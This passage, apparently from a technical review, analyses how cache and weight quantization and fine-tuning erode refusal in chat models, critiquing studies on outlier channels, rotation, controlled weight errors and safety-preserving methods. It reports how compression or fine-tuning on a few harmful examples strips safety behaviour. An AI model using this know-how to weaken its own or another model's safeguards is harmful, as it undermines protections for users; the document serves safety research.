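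This looks more like indecision than a loss of safety training. Xu and colleagues offer a simple model that predicts it. If a request lies a distance m on the refusing side of a threshold, and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ in that direction, the chance of a flip is

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This gives 31% when m is half of σ, and 0.1% when m is three times σ. Requests just on the other side of the threshold flip towards refusal in the same way. A model that refuses only 63% of AdvBench probably has many requests near the threshold.

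Two of their other results fit this explanation. Compressing any single layer of Mistral to 3 bits flipped at least 12 of the model's 328 refusals, whereas 18 of Qwen's 28 layers could each be compressed this way without flipping any. When they added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Mistral's flip rate at 4 bits fell from 15.2% to 0.6%, as expected if the instruction moves requests away from the threshold. They did not measure how many answers random noise of the same size would change, so the 15.2% has no baseline.

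Yi 1.5 9B is a better example. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points while its perplexity rose by about a quarter. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text and may not reflect damage to particular skills. Xu and colleagues did not run the instruction-following test on Yi, only on Qwen2.5 7B.

Quantizing the cache damaged Qwen's general abilities. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits, where it could hardly predict text at all. Its instruction following also declined before its refusal did. At 8 bits, the share of formatting instructions it followed fell from 69.5% to 59.9%, while its refusal rate on AdvBench stayed at 99%. At 6 bits, it followed only 16.8%. Qwen's 90% flip rate is therefore not evidence that outliers harm refusal in particular.

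The refusal labels are also hard to interpret when the model is broken. At 4 bits, WildGuard labelled Qwen's responses as refusals for 97% of the safe questions in the excessive-refusal test, but for only 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. WildGuard probably labels meaningless text differently depending on the question, since Qwen is unlikely to have started refusing safe questions and complying with harmful requests.

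Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite error. Xu and colleagues examined 16 harmful requests that the model answered when they compressed only the keys to 3 bits, but apparently refused when they compressed the values too. The answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters, while the supposed refusals were mostly garbled and averaged 76. The classifier may therefore have counted some gibberish as refusal, making Llama appear more resistant to compression than it is.

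Measures of refusal also disagree when a server saves memory by deleting tokens from the cache. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) reports that refusal in long padded prompts fell sharply according to a keyword test but was near its maximum according to a classifier. Keeping more of the earliest tokens partly restored the keyword score. Those tokens include the attention sinks, but also the start of the prompt.

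Xu and colleagues explain the gap between refusal and perplexity by how little of an activation h lies in the subspace that controls refusal. For a subspace with r dimensions out of d, they define

α = (‖Πh‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d)

where Πh is the part of h inside the subspace. Under noise that is equally strong in all directions, the signal-to-noise ratio inside the subspace is α times the overall ratio. The abstract gives refusal as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full activation. This figure comes from assuming that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, not from measuring it.

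### Per-Channel Reduction

To find out whether outliers cause the damage, Xu and colleagues compared a shared scale with separate ones. They first compressed one layer at a time to 3 bits and picked the critical layer, the one that flipped the most refusals. There they computed the Per-Channel Reduction:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with one scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale for the whole layer)

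If 20 refusals flip with a shared scale and 2 with separate scales, PCR is 90%. A high value means sharing the scale caused most of the flips.

Proposition 1 in the paper links this to the sizes of the channels. On a fine grid, the average squared rounding error is step²/12, which is proportional to the square of the range. Let R be the largest channel range in the layer, R_c the range of channel c, and S the set of channels that matter for safety. The corresponding reduction in squared error on those channels is

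PCR_MSE = 1 − (average of R_c² over S) / R²

With a range of 2 next to an outlier of 64, this is 1 − 4/4,096, or 99.9%. With a range of 60 it is only 12%, because the channel is so large that the shared scale already suits it. (The formula is not exact for the small channel, since values that all round to zero lose only their own size, but the true reduction is still above 99%.)

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which compression can destroy refusal:

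- Outlier-crushes-safety: refusal lies on ordinary channels, and outliers make the shared step too coarse for them. PCR is above 70%, and finer scales should help.
- Outlier-as-safety: refusal lies on the outlier channels themselves. PCR is below 30%, finer scales should not help, and the critical layers need 16 bits.
- Multi-layer dilution: many layers each lose a little, so repairing one of them is not enough.

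Values from 30 to 70% count as mixed. The next table gives the results for the nine main models. The flip counts are calculated from the published percentages on the paper's own 63 prompts. The last column gives flip rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Flips at the critical layer, shared → separate scales | PCR | Repair | Flip rate before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 → 0 of 56 | 100% | Groups of 64 | 91.8% → 2.7% (2 bits) |
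| DeepSeek 7B | 16 → 2 of 48 | 87.5% | Groups of 64 | 51.6% → 7.6% (3 bits) |
| Mistral 7B | 13 → 3 of 38 | 76.9% | Groups of 64 | 15.2% → 7.3% (4 bits) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 → 1 of 48 | 75.0% | Groups of 64 | 46.2% → 2.5% (2 bits) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 → 3 of 51 | 70.0% | Groups of 64 | 0.8% → 0.2% (4 bits) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 → 4 of 46 | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% (3 bits) |
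| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 15 of 48 | 54.5% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% (4 bits) |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 8 → 4 of 34 | 50.0% | Groups of 64 | 19.9% → 5.4% (3 bits) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 → 3 of 34 | 40% here, 88.9% on AdvBench | Groups of 64 | 10.2% → 4.2% (4 bits) |

The repairs prevented 52 to 98% of the flips in the eight models that had more than a few. Scales for groups of 64 add about 3% to the size of the compressed cache, while Phi's repair adds 47%. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. It also led to a good repair for OLMo 2 7B, which was not used to develop the method. Groups of 64 cut that model's flip rate from 64.3% to 1.8%.

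The best evidence that shared scales cause the flips comes from KIVI, an existing method with one scale per key channel. In Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits, KIVI cut the flip rate from 90.3% to 13.8%, although the average squared error in the cache rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Protecting the smaller channels evidently mattered more than reducing the average error. However, Xu and colleagues don't report perplexity under KIVI or after their own repairs, so the model's other abilities may have recovered just as much.

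PCR is a weak predictor of how much finer scales help. Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted the right direction in every model. But KIVI didn't increase the flip rate in any of the eight models they tried, so always predicting that finer scales help would have done as well. At 2 bits, KIVI prevented 22% of flips in DeepSeek, which has a PCR of 87.5%, and 43% in Yi, which has a PCR of 50%.

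### No clear case of refusal in outlier channels

No model in the study shows the second failure mode, the one closest to the overlap claim. The lowest PCR in the main results is 50%, and even Mixtral's 40% on the small prompt set is well above the 30% limit. The paper nevertheless describes Qwen2.5 7B as a case of outlier-as-safety when it discusses rotation.

Qwen's category also depends on the prompts. On AdvBench, compressing its critical layer flipped 427 of 515 refusals with a shared scale and 110 with separate scales. Its PCR is therefore 74%, which is in the high range. Only two of its layers flipped more than 20% of refusals on their own, so under the published rules the recommendation would then be groups of 64. But groups of 64 only cut Qwen's flip rate from 90.3% to 88.2%.

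Several other PCR values are based on very few prompts. Gemma's 100% comes from a drop from three flips to none, and Yi's 50% from a drop from eight to four. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 20 AdvBench requests for Mistral 7B and recalculated PCR, the middle 90% of the results ranged from 0 to 100%.

Even a reliable PCR of 50% wouldn't show that half of the relevant channels are outliers. At 3 bits, a channel has only eight levels, even with its own scale. If the critical layer needs finer values than that, some refusals will still flip with separate scales, whichever channels they depend on. Proposition 1 is about squared error, and a large reduction in squared error can leave many flips or none, depending on how close the requests are to the threshold.

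The paper also describes outlier channels in two conflicting ways. Its account of the method describes safety channels that coincide with outliers as "already well-resolved" under a shared scale, but its discussion describes shared scales that "crush the very features they must preserve" in the same kind of model. The proposition supports only the narrower claim that separate scales would not improve these channels much. Eight levels over a range of 64 may or may not be enough for the model.

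Finally, Qwen's critical layer is its first. That layer computes each token's key and value from that token alone, because attention has not yet moved information between tokens. Its cache therefore encodes the individual tokens in a request and cannot encode a decision about the request as a whole. Damaging this cache corrupts the input to every later layer. The collapse in perplexity fits that explanation better than it fits the idea that Qwen's safety is concentrated in the first layer.

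### Compressing outlier channels alone

Xu and colleagues also compressed selected channels of the critical layer to 3 bits and left the rest at 16. They defined outliers as the 5% of channels with the largest activations. These are the results on AdvBench:

| Channels compressed | Qwen2.5 7B, refusals flipped (of 515) | Mistral 7B, refusals flipped (of 328) |
|---|---|---|
| All, shared scale | 427 | 73 |
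| Outliers only (5%) | 83 | 20 |
| All except outliers (95%) | 387 | 50 |
| Random 5% | 0 | 10 |
| Random 50% | 254 | 34 |
| Smallest 50% | 0 | 12 |

Rounding outlier channels harms refusal more than rounding the same number of random channels, which mildly supports the idea that refusal depends on the outliers. But the comparison doesn't control for the size of the error, and rounding a channel with large values can produce a much larger error than rounding one with small values. And in both models, most of the damage occurs even when the outlier channels are not rounded.

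On the small prompt set, compressing DeepSeek 7B's outliers alone flipped no refusals, and compressing all the other channels flipped one, but compressing everything together flipped 16. We would expect this if outliers do damage by widening the quantization step for the other channels, provided that the partial tests computed a new step from the selected channels only. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the tests did this. If the tests kept the old step, the result would instead mean that each set of channels can compensate when the other is compressed.

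Yi 1.5 9B is the only one of the nine main models in which compressing the outlier channels flipped more refusals than compressing all the other channels together (six prompts versus three).

### Cache channels and residual-stream coordinates

None of these results directly tests the overlap claim, because cache channels are not coordinates of the residual stream. A key is the product of a learned matrix and the normalized residual-stream vector h:

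kⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ · hᵢ

Each channel j can therefore combine all the coordinates i. In Mistral Small 24B, each layer maps 5,120 coordinates to 1,024 key channels. A difference between harmful and harmless prompts on a single coordinate could spread over hundreds of channels, and a difference spread over thousands of coordinates could end up on a single channel.

Keys carry information about harmfulness. *AnchorKV* (2026) applied the difference-in-means method to the keys of one layer and found a direction along which a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. As in the residual stream, finding such a direction doesn't show how many channels it uses.

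The role of keys in attention also makes general damage more likely. Keys help determine which tokens a head attends to, and a head that attends to the wrong tokens will impair any task that relies on it. At 4 bits, compressing only Qwen's keys flipped 475 of 515 refusals, while compressing only its values flipped 3. Keys also caused most of the damage in nearly all the other models.

Xu and colleagues tried to connect the cache to the residual stream by computing refusal directions in the residual stream and measuring how much of the quantization error lies along them. The error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral 7B. But Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, so the share along the refusal direction was less than twice as high (5.7% against 3.1%). They also do not explain how they convert between the error, which is a vector of cache channels, and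 the refusal direction, which is a vector of residual-stream coordinates.

### Rotating the channels before rounding

QuaRot and SpinQuant, two compression methods, deal with outliers by rotating the vector before rounding it. Rotating queries and keys by the same matrix preserves their dot products, so rotation alone changes the size of individual entries but not which tokens a head attends to. QuaRot uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have magnitude 1/√n for n channels. With 128 channels, a single value of 32 contributes only 32/√128, or about 2.8, to each rotated entry. If the other channels lie between −1 and 1, the total range falls from 33 to roughly 8, and the rounding step shrinks to about a quarter of its size. SpinQuant learns its rotation instead of using a fixed matrix.

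Xu and colleagues applied a QuaRot-style rotation to the keys and values of four models. The table shows AdvBench flip rates without and with rotation.

| Model | PCR | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 91.7% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 15.2% → 10.7% | 80.2% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 0.8% → 1.0% | 58.1% → 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5% | 90.3% → 78.6% | 80.2% → 92.4% |

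Rotation helped in five of the eight cases and made almost no difference in two. These gains are further evidence that the coarse shared step causes much of the damage. They also suggest that refusal doesn't depend on outlier channels staying separate during storage, since rotation mixes all the channels of a head before rounding.

The exception is Qwen at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between Qwen's refusal and its outlier channels, which rotation dilutes. If that were the reason, rotation should also do harm at 4 bits, but it helped there.

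The same reversal can occur in a simple calculation that assumes nothing about refusal. Suppose there are 128 channels, with two at 32, one at −32 and the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1. Rotation reduces the total squared error from about 55 to under 20 at 4 bits, but increases it from about 380 to about 900 at 2 bits. Without rotation at 2 bits, the small channels round to zero, so their errors are only as large as their original values. Rotation spreads the coarse rounding error over all the channels, and the error in a small channel can then be much larger than its original value. Gemma and Mistral still improved at 2 bits, so the outcome must depend on how many outliers a model has and how large they are.

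The difference may not mean much in any case. Without rotation, Qwen's flip rate was lower at 2 bits than at 4, although its perplexity was even higher. In a model this badly damaged, a 12-point change in the classifier's labels is weak evidence about where refusal is stored.

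## Weight quantization compared with random errors of the same size

Weight quantization rounds the model's own parameters rather than the keys and values it stores while writing a reply. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually copies with 4-bit weights. Users mostly check that such a copy is still capable and assume that it refuses the same requests as the original, but audits disagree about whether it does.

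### What the audits found

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized versions of four models. They used four methods that round a finished model and two that train the model while rounding its weights. Both kinds could make a model less safe, and the training-based methods did worse. No method was consistently safest across models, precisions and tests.

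Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, report much larger effects. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of AdvBench requests before quantization and 17–42% after 4-bit quantization with each of three methods. But all three methods also fine-tune the model, here on ten harmless conversations, and fine-tuning alone can weaken refusal. The 8-bit versions gave harmful answers nearly as often (15–42%), although 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller, so most of the increase probably comes from the fine-tuning.

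The fourth method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning and uses sample activations to decide which weights to protect most from rounding. Chen and colleagues tested it with altered sampling settings, under which even the original Llama 2 answered 18 to 30% of the requests. AWQ raised these rates by 4.5 to 17 percentage points at 4 bits and by nearly as much at 8 bits, so the size of the rounding error again does not easily explain the increase.

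Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for copies that would pass a quality check but had lost refusal. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and precision, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality fell by less than two points or rose, while refusal fell by at least ten. A tenth, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit. (Labels such as Q2_K and Q4_K_M denote formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. The digit is the nominal number of bits. GPTQ is another common 4-bit method.)

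| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
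| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

These builds partly meet the test for the dependence claim, because refusal fell while another measure held up. But that measure, BERTScore, is weak. It compares a text with a reference answer, and its eight-point rise for Llama 3.2 1B after rounding is unlikely to reflect a real improvement.

Kadadekar also found that safety-associated neurons in the AWQ and GPTQ builds had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. Safety-associated neurons were defined as the 5% in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The ratio did not distinguish the builds that lost refusal from those that kept it, and Kadadekar warns that it does not establish what caused the loss. Neurons with large activations are more likely to show a large difference between prompts, and they may also have larger errors whatever they encode.

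Other audits find smaller or opposite effects. Kaya cites *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) among the studies that find either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusal.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya considered two explanations for the disagreement. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is one of many ways to change them by the same amount. The first explanation is that any change of that size might raise or lower refusal, depending on the model, and the audits disagreed because they tested different models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Aligned but Fragile* that generic disturbances, such as random noise in the parameters, may be enough to weaken safety. The second explanation is that the particular pattern of rounding errors matters.

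Kaya tested Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and registered the main tests before collecting their data, though only in a private repository. Most of the quantized copies came from MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, which by default rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels and gives every group of 64 weights its own scale.

Kaya used two settings. In the forced start, Kaya fixed the first eight tokens of each reply to the opening of a compliant answer and measured how often the model went on to produce harmful content, using 562 harmful requests. In the free start, the model wrote its reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts from the first token. Another language model judged the replies.

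Kaya first measured how much the verdicts change under rounding to 8 bits, which should matter little because it leaves a model's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. In the forced start, it still altered the wording of most replies and changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of the prompts. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Evidence that quantization has weakened refusal therefore requires a larger change in this share than the one at 8 bits, not just a few changed verdicts.

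At 4 bits, it moved in two of the six tests:

- In the forced start, Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0%. The 95% interval for this shift of 6.2 points runs from 2.8 to 9.8.
- In the free start, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, a shift of −10.3 points (−14.0 to −6.2).

Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either setting. Kaya also labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which version had produced them. The shift for Qwen2.5 is larger with these labels than with the automatic judge's, at 19.4 points with an interval from 6 to 33. Much of the difference comes from replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply, which the judge often counted as harmless.

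The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so its lower compliance doesn't mean that it became better at recognizing harm.

General damage doesn't explain the two shifts well either. Kaya measured it as the drop in the probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. By this measure, Llama was the least damaged of the three models but had the largest shift. A 4-bit floating-point format called MXFP4 did the most damage to Qwen2.5 but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged. However, Kaya did not test specific skills, so abilities other than refusal may also have changed.

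### Errors of the same size in other patterns

To separate the pattern of the error from its size, Kaya built full-precision models with artificial errors. For a weight matrix W, the rounding error is

E = (W after rounding) − W

so the quantized model uses W + E. A full-precision model with exactly these weights reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points, which rules out the storage format as the cause. Each artificial error tests a different explanation:

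- The mirrored error, −E, changes every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a model became more compliant under any disturbance, it would also do so here.
- The shuffled errors keep the values of E but reassign them among the 64 weights of each group. They would have the same effect as E if only the sizes of the errors mattered.
- The Gaussian errors are random numbers, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same total amount. They test whether that total is enough to produce the shift.
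- The scaled errors, ½E and 2E, show whether behaviour changes gradually with the error or only once the model starts to break down.

The table gives the resulting shifts in percentage points, along with those from other 4-bit methods. A positive number means more harmful content or more compliance.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
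| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The six random errors changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, so neither model shifts in a fixed direction whenever its weights change. Reversing the quantization error reversed the sign of the shift in both models. Neither reversed-error result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the result for the real error. Between the reversed error and the doubled error, compliance changed almost linearly, by +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen and −7.2 in Llama. Half the error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant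 but barely affected its predictions on ordinary text, so a perplexity check would probably miss the change.

These results count against treating quantization simply as noise. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents that call software tools, proposes such an account for weights, much like the one Xu and colleagues give for the cache: the noise averages roughly zero, and only decisions with thin margins flip. But reversing the sign of such noise gives the same kind of noise, so the mirrored error should shift the overall rate in the same direction as the real one. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results is the part of the shift that reverses with the error, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. For Llama these are

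(−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 and (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3

and for Qwen they are +4.6 and +1.6. So most of each shift looks like a push in one direction that many prompts share. Thin margins can still determine which prompts flip. Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which the most weakly held refusals were the ones that broke, although random noise predicted too few flips.

The experiment does not show that rounding errors differ as a class from random errors. Any small, fixed change to the weights should have an effect roughly proportional to its size, and reversing the change should reverse the effect. A random error that shifts a model would therefore also produce a straight line, and one Gaussian error shifted Llama by 6.5 points.

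In Llama, the random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. In Qwen, the distance is 2.8. Kaya's interval for the difference between the real and random errors in Llama, −12.3 to −5.9, reflects variation between prompts but not between random draws. Kaya acknowledges that six draws give only a rough estimate, and they can't rule out that Llama's rounding error has an unusually large effect on refusal for an error of its size. The results still show that errors of the same size can have very different effects on refusal.

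The other methods support that conclusion. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model. Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight, including scales, compared with 4.5 for the default, but an MLX copy with 5 bits per weight still shifted Qwen by 4.1 points. Kadadekar's audit also found that no Q4_K_M build changed refusal by more than 3 points, as scored by the judge model.

The two studies disagree about how AWQ and GPTQ affect Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that both methods lowered its refusal rate by over 20 points, while Kaya found no shift under AWQ and lower compliance under GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and different software, and two implementations of the same method can produce different rounding errors.

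### The refusal direction under quantization

The errors might change refusal by moving activations along the refusal direction r. If so, builds that comply more should have activations lower along r. For each build, Kaya measured how far the activation at the start of the reply had moved along r compared with the original model.

The real errors moved both models as predicted. In Qwen2.5 3B, the position fell by 0.80 in the forced start, by 0.36 with half the error, and by 2.16 with twice the error. In Llama 3.2 3B, which became less compliant in the free start, the position rose by 0.13. The mirrored errors moved each model in the opposite direction.

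But the position also moved in builds whose behaviour stayed the same. In Qwen, MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61 and one Gaussian error lowered it by 0.66, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. Qwen's default 4-bit copy had an even lower position in the free start (−1.42), where its compliance did not change significantly. In Llama, doubling the error caused the largest drop in compliance but moved the position down instead of up. Across all builds, position and behaviour were only weakly related, with rank correlations of −0.44 in Qwen (p = 0.10) and −0.54 in Llama (p = 0.047). A build's position along r therefore does not reliably predict whether its refusal behaviour has changed.

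Quantization hardly changes the refusal direction r. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) recomputed r after quantizing Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), the 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.990 to 0.996, and the most effective direction still came from the same layer and token. Removing this direction still suppressed refusal, and adding it still induced refusal.

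Chhabra and Khalili contrast this with pruning, which compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. After pruning, the cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.90, and they argue that this explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Part of the contrast may come from their method, because in most pruned models the best direction came from a different layer or token than in the original model. Directions from different layers or tokens would differ somewhat even within the original model. The cosine was 0.90 in the one pruned model where the layer and token both stayed the same.

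A preserved direction doesn't guarantee preserved refusal. Kadadekar found cosines above 0.97 in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, including the Llama 3.2 1B build that lost 68 points of refusal. One possible reason follows from the definition of r. If quantization adds the same vector c to every activation, then

r_new = (harmful mean + c) − (harmless mean + c) = r

and the cosine is exactly 1. Yet every prompt has moved along r, and some may have crossed the threshold between refusing and complying. Kaya's measurement can detect such a common movement, but a cosine can't.

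### What a test of outlier coordinates would need

Chhabra and Khalili's result is also weak evidence about outliers, because both quantization methods they used protect outliers. LLM.int8() processes outlier features at 16 bits, and AWQ reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large activations. The direction might be less stable under a method that treated all coordinates alike.

Outliers affect weight quantization differently from cache quantization, where they make the shared rounding step coarser. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) finds no sign of substantial outliers in the weights themselves. But a weight's error is multiplied by the activation it reads. If h is the input and Eᵢ is the column of errors in the weights that read coordinate i, then

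(W + E)h = Wh + Σᵢ hᵢ·Eᵢ

An error of 0.01 in one weight changes the output by 0.01 when hᵢ = 1 and by 0.5 when hᵢ = 50. A few columns that multiply outlier coordinates could therefore cause much of the output error while making up a tiny part of E.

Kaya's controls can't show whether this is what happens. Shuffling reassigns errors among neighbouring columns, so a weight that multiplies an outlier coordinate still gets an error of ordinary size. Reversing E would reverse the shift, and shuffled errors would average out, whether the shift came from errors in those columns or in any others. The AWQ results don't help much either. AWQ removed Llama's shift, as expected if errors at large activations caused it, but left most of Qwen's. It also changes the errors in all the other weights.

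The pattern of the error therefore matters for refusal, but no study has traced the effect to outlier coordinates. A direct test would split E into the errors in weights that read or write outlier coordinates and all the remaining errors, then add each part separately to the original model. If Kaya's near-linear relation holds, the two shifts should add up to roughly the full one. The comparison models would need errors at randomly chosen ordinary coordinates, scaled up to disturb the output equally, because weight errors of the same size would have less effect there. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they compressed only the outlier channels of the cache, but they did not equalize the disturbance.

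The test would also need dozens of random draws, because six left so much uncertainty. It would have to measure specific skills as well as refusal. If safety behaviours depend on a few outlier dimensions, the outlier part of E should account for most of the shift in refusal.

### Quantization methods designed to preserve safety

Several methods try to protect safety during quantization without establishing which parts of the model it depends on. Chen and colleagues (2025) score each weight by its size multiplied by the gradient of the loss, and retrain only the highest-scoring weights to match the original model's answers. In a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, retraining the top 20% of weights reduced harmful answers from 42.2% to 13.9%, retraining the top 60% reduced them to 1.8%, and retraining all the weights reduced them to 1.6%. These results are not evidence that safety depends on a small set of weights,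 because the best ones required retraining more than half of the weights and the study did not compare the chosen weights with random ones.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, where activation outliers do more damage. It first transforms the activations so that the quantized model's predictions stay close to those of the chat model and far from those of the base model, which had no safety training. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Ability is the average accuracy on 11 general tasks.

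| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | Ability | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.2 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 118.4 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| QuaRot (fixed rotation) | 8.8 | 63.0 | 54.8 |
| OSTQuant (learned rotation and scaling) | 8.3 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| Wee and colleagues' method | 8.4 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

Spreading out the outliers by rotation restored most of the safety and ability scores, so the collapse under plain rounding was not specific to safety. Wee and colleagues' method scored a further 2.6 points higher than OSTQuant on SafetyBench, with almost no change in ability. The gains were under one point in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B.

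SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model can score well on it and still answer harmful requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also tests models on three sets of harmful prompts, one of them in English, Korean and Arabic.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair models that fine-tuning has made less safe. It chooses the rounding parameters so that activations on harmful prompts move away from those on harmless ones, while outputs on harmless prompts stay nearly the same. In a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with 8-bit weights and activations, this reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

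## Fine-tuning experiments and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, even when the fine-tuning examples are harmless. One explanation is that safety behaviour depends on a few parts of the model that further training easily overwrites. Outlier activation dimensions could be among those parts, but almost all the evidence concerns weights, layers or the wording of replies.

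### How much safety models lose

In 2023, a group led by Xiangyu Qi found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured both effects in Llama 2 7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The model's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 88.9% after training on 100 harmful examples, and to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries. In Gemma 1.1 7B, training on the same summaries raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

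The problem persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They trained either all the weights or only a small set of added matrices, a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources.

| Model and training | Harmful replies, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
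|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights, 100 examples | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, 100 examples | 6.2% → 2.4% | 68.6 → 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 6.2% → 44.8% | 68.6 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights, 100 examples | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 7.3% → 9.1% | 74.3 → 71.7 |

The safety loss in the first row partly reflects general damage, because Llama also lost almost a third of its MMLU score above the 25 points expected from guessing. The third row is better evidence that safety is unusually fragile, because Llama lost 41% of its safe replies but only 8% of its above-chance MMLU score. The dependence claim requires that safety can suffer much more than general knowledge, as it did here, but nothing in these results links the loss to outliers.

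The loss also doesn't require unusual training examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The model still gave harmful replies to 53% of the test requests, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples.

### A narrow pathway near the output

Guo and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the late layers. For each reply in a set, they computed g, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to a block of weights, and then the matrix

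F = average of g·gᵀ

The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix F measure how sharply the probability of the replies changes along different directions in weight space. The top eigenvalues made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the top eigenvalue in one MLP matrix of the last layer was 11.2 times as large for refusals, but only 1.2 times as large for science answers.

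The concentration may arise partly because refusals resemble one another. Their gradients are probably similar too, and similar gradients give F a few dominant directions. Labunets made a related argument about the first words of refusals. As with activations, sensitivity concentrated in a few directions need not be concentrated in a few coordinates.

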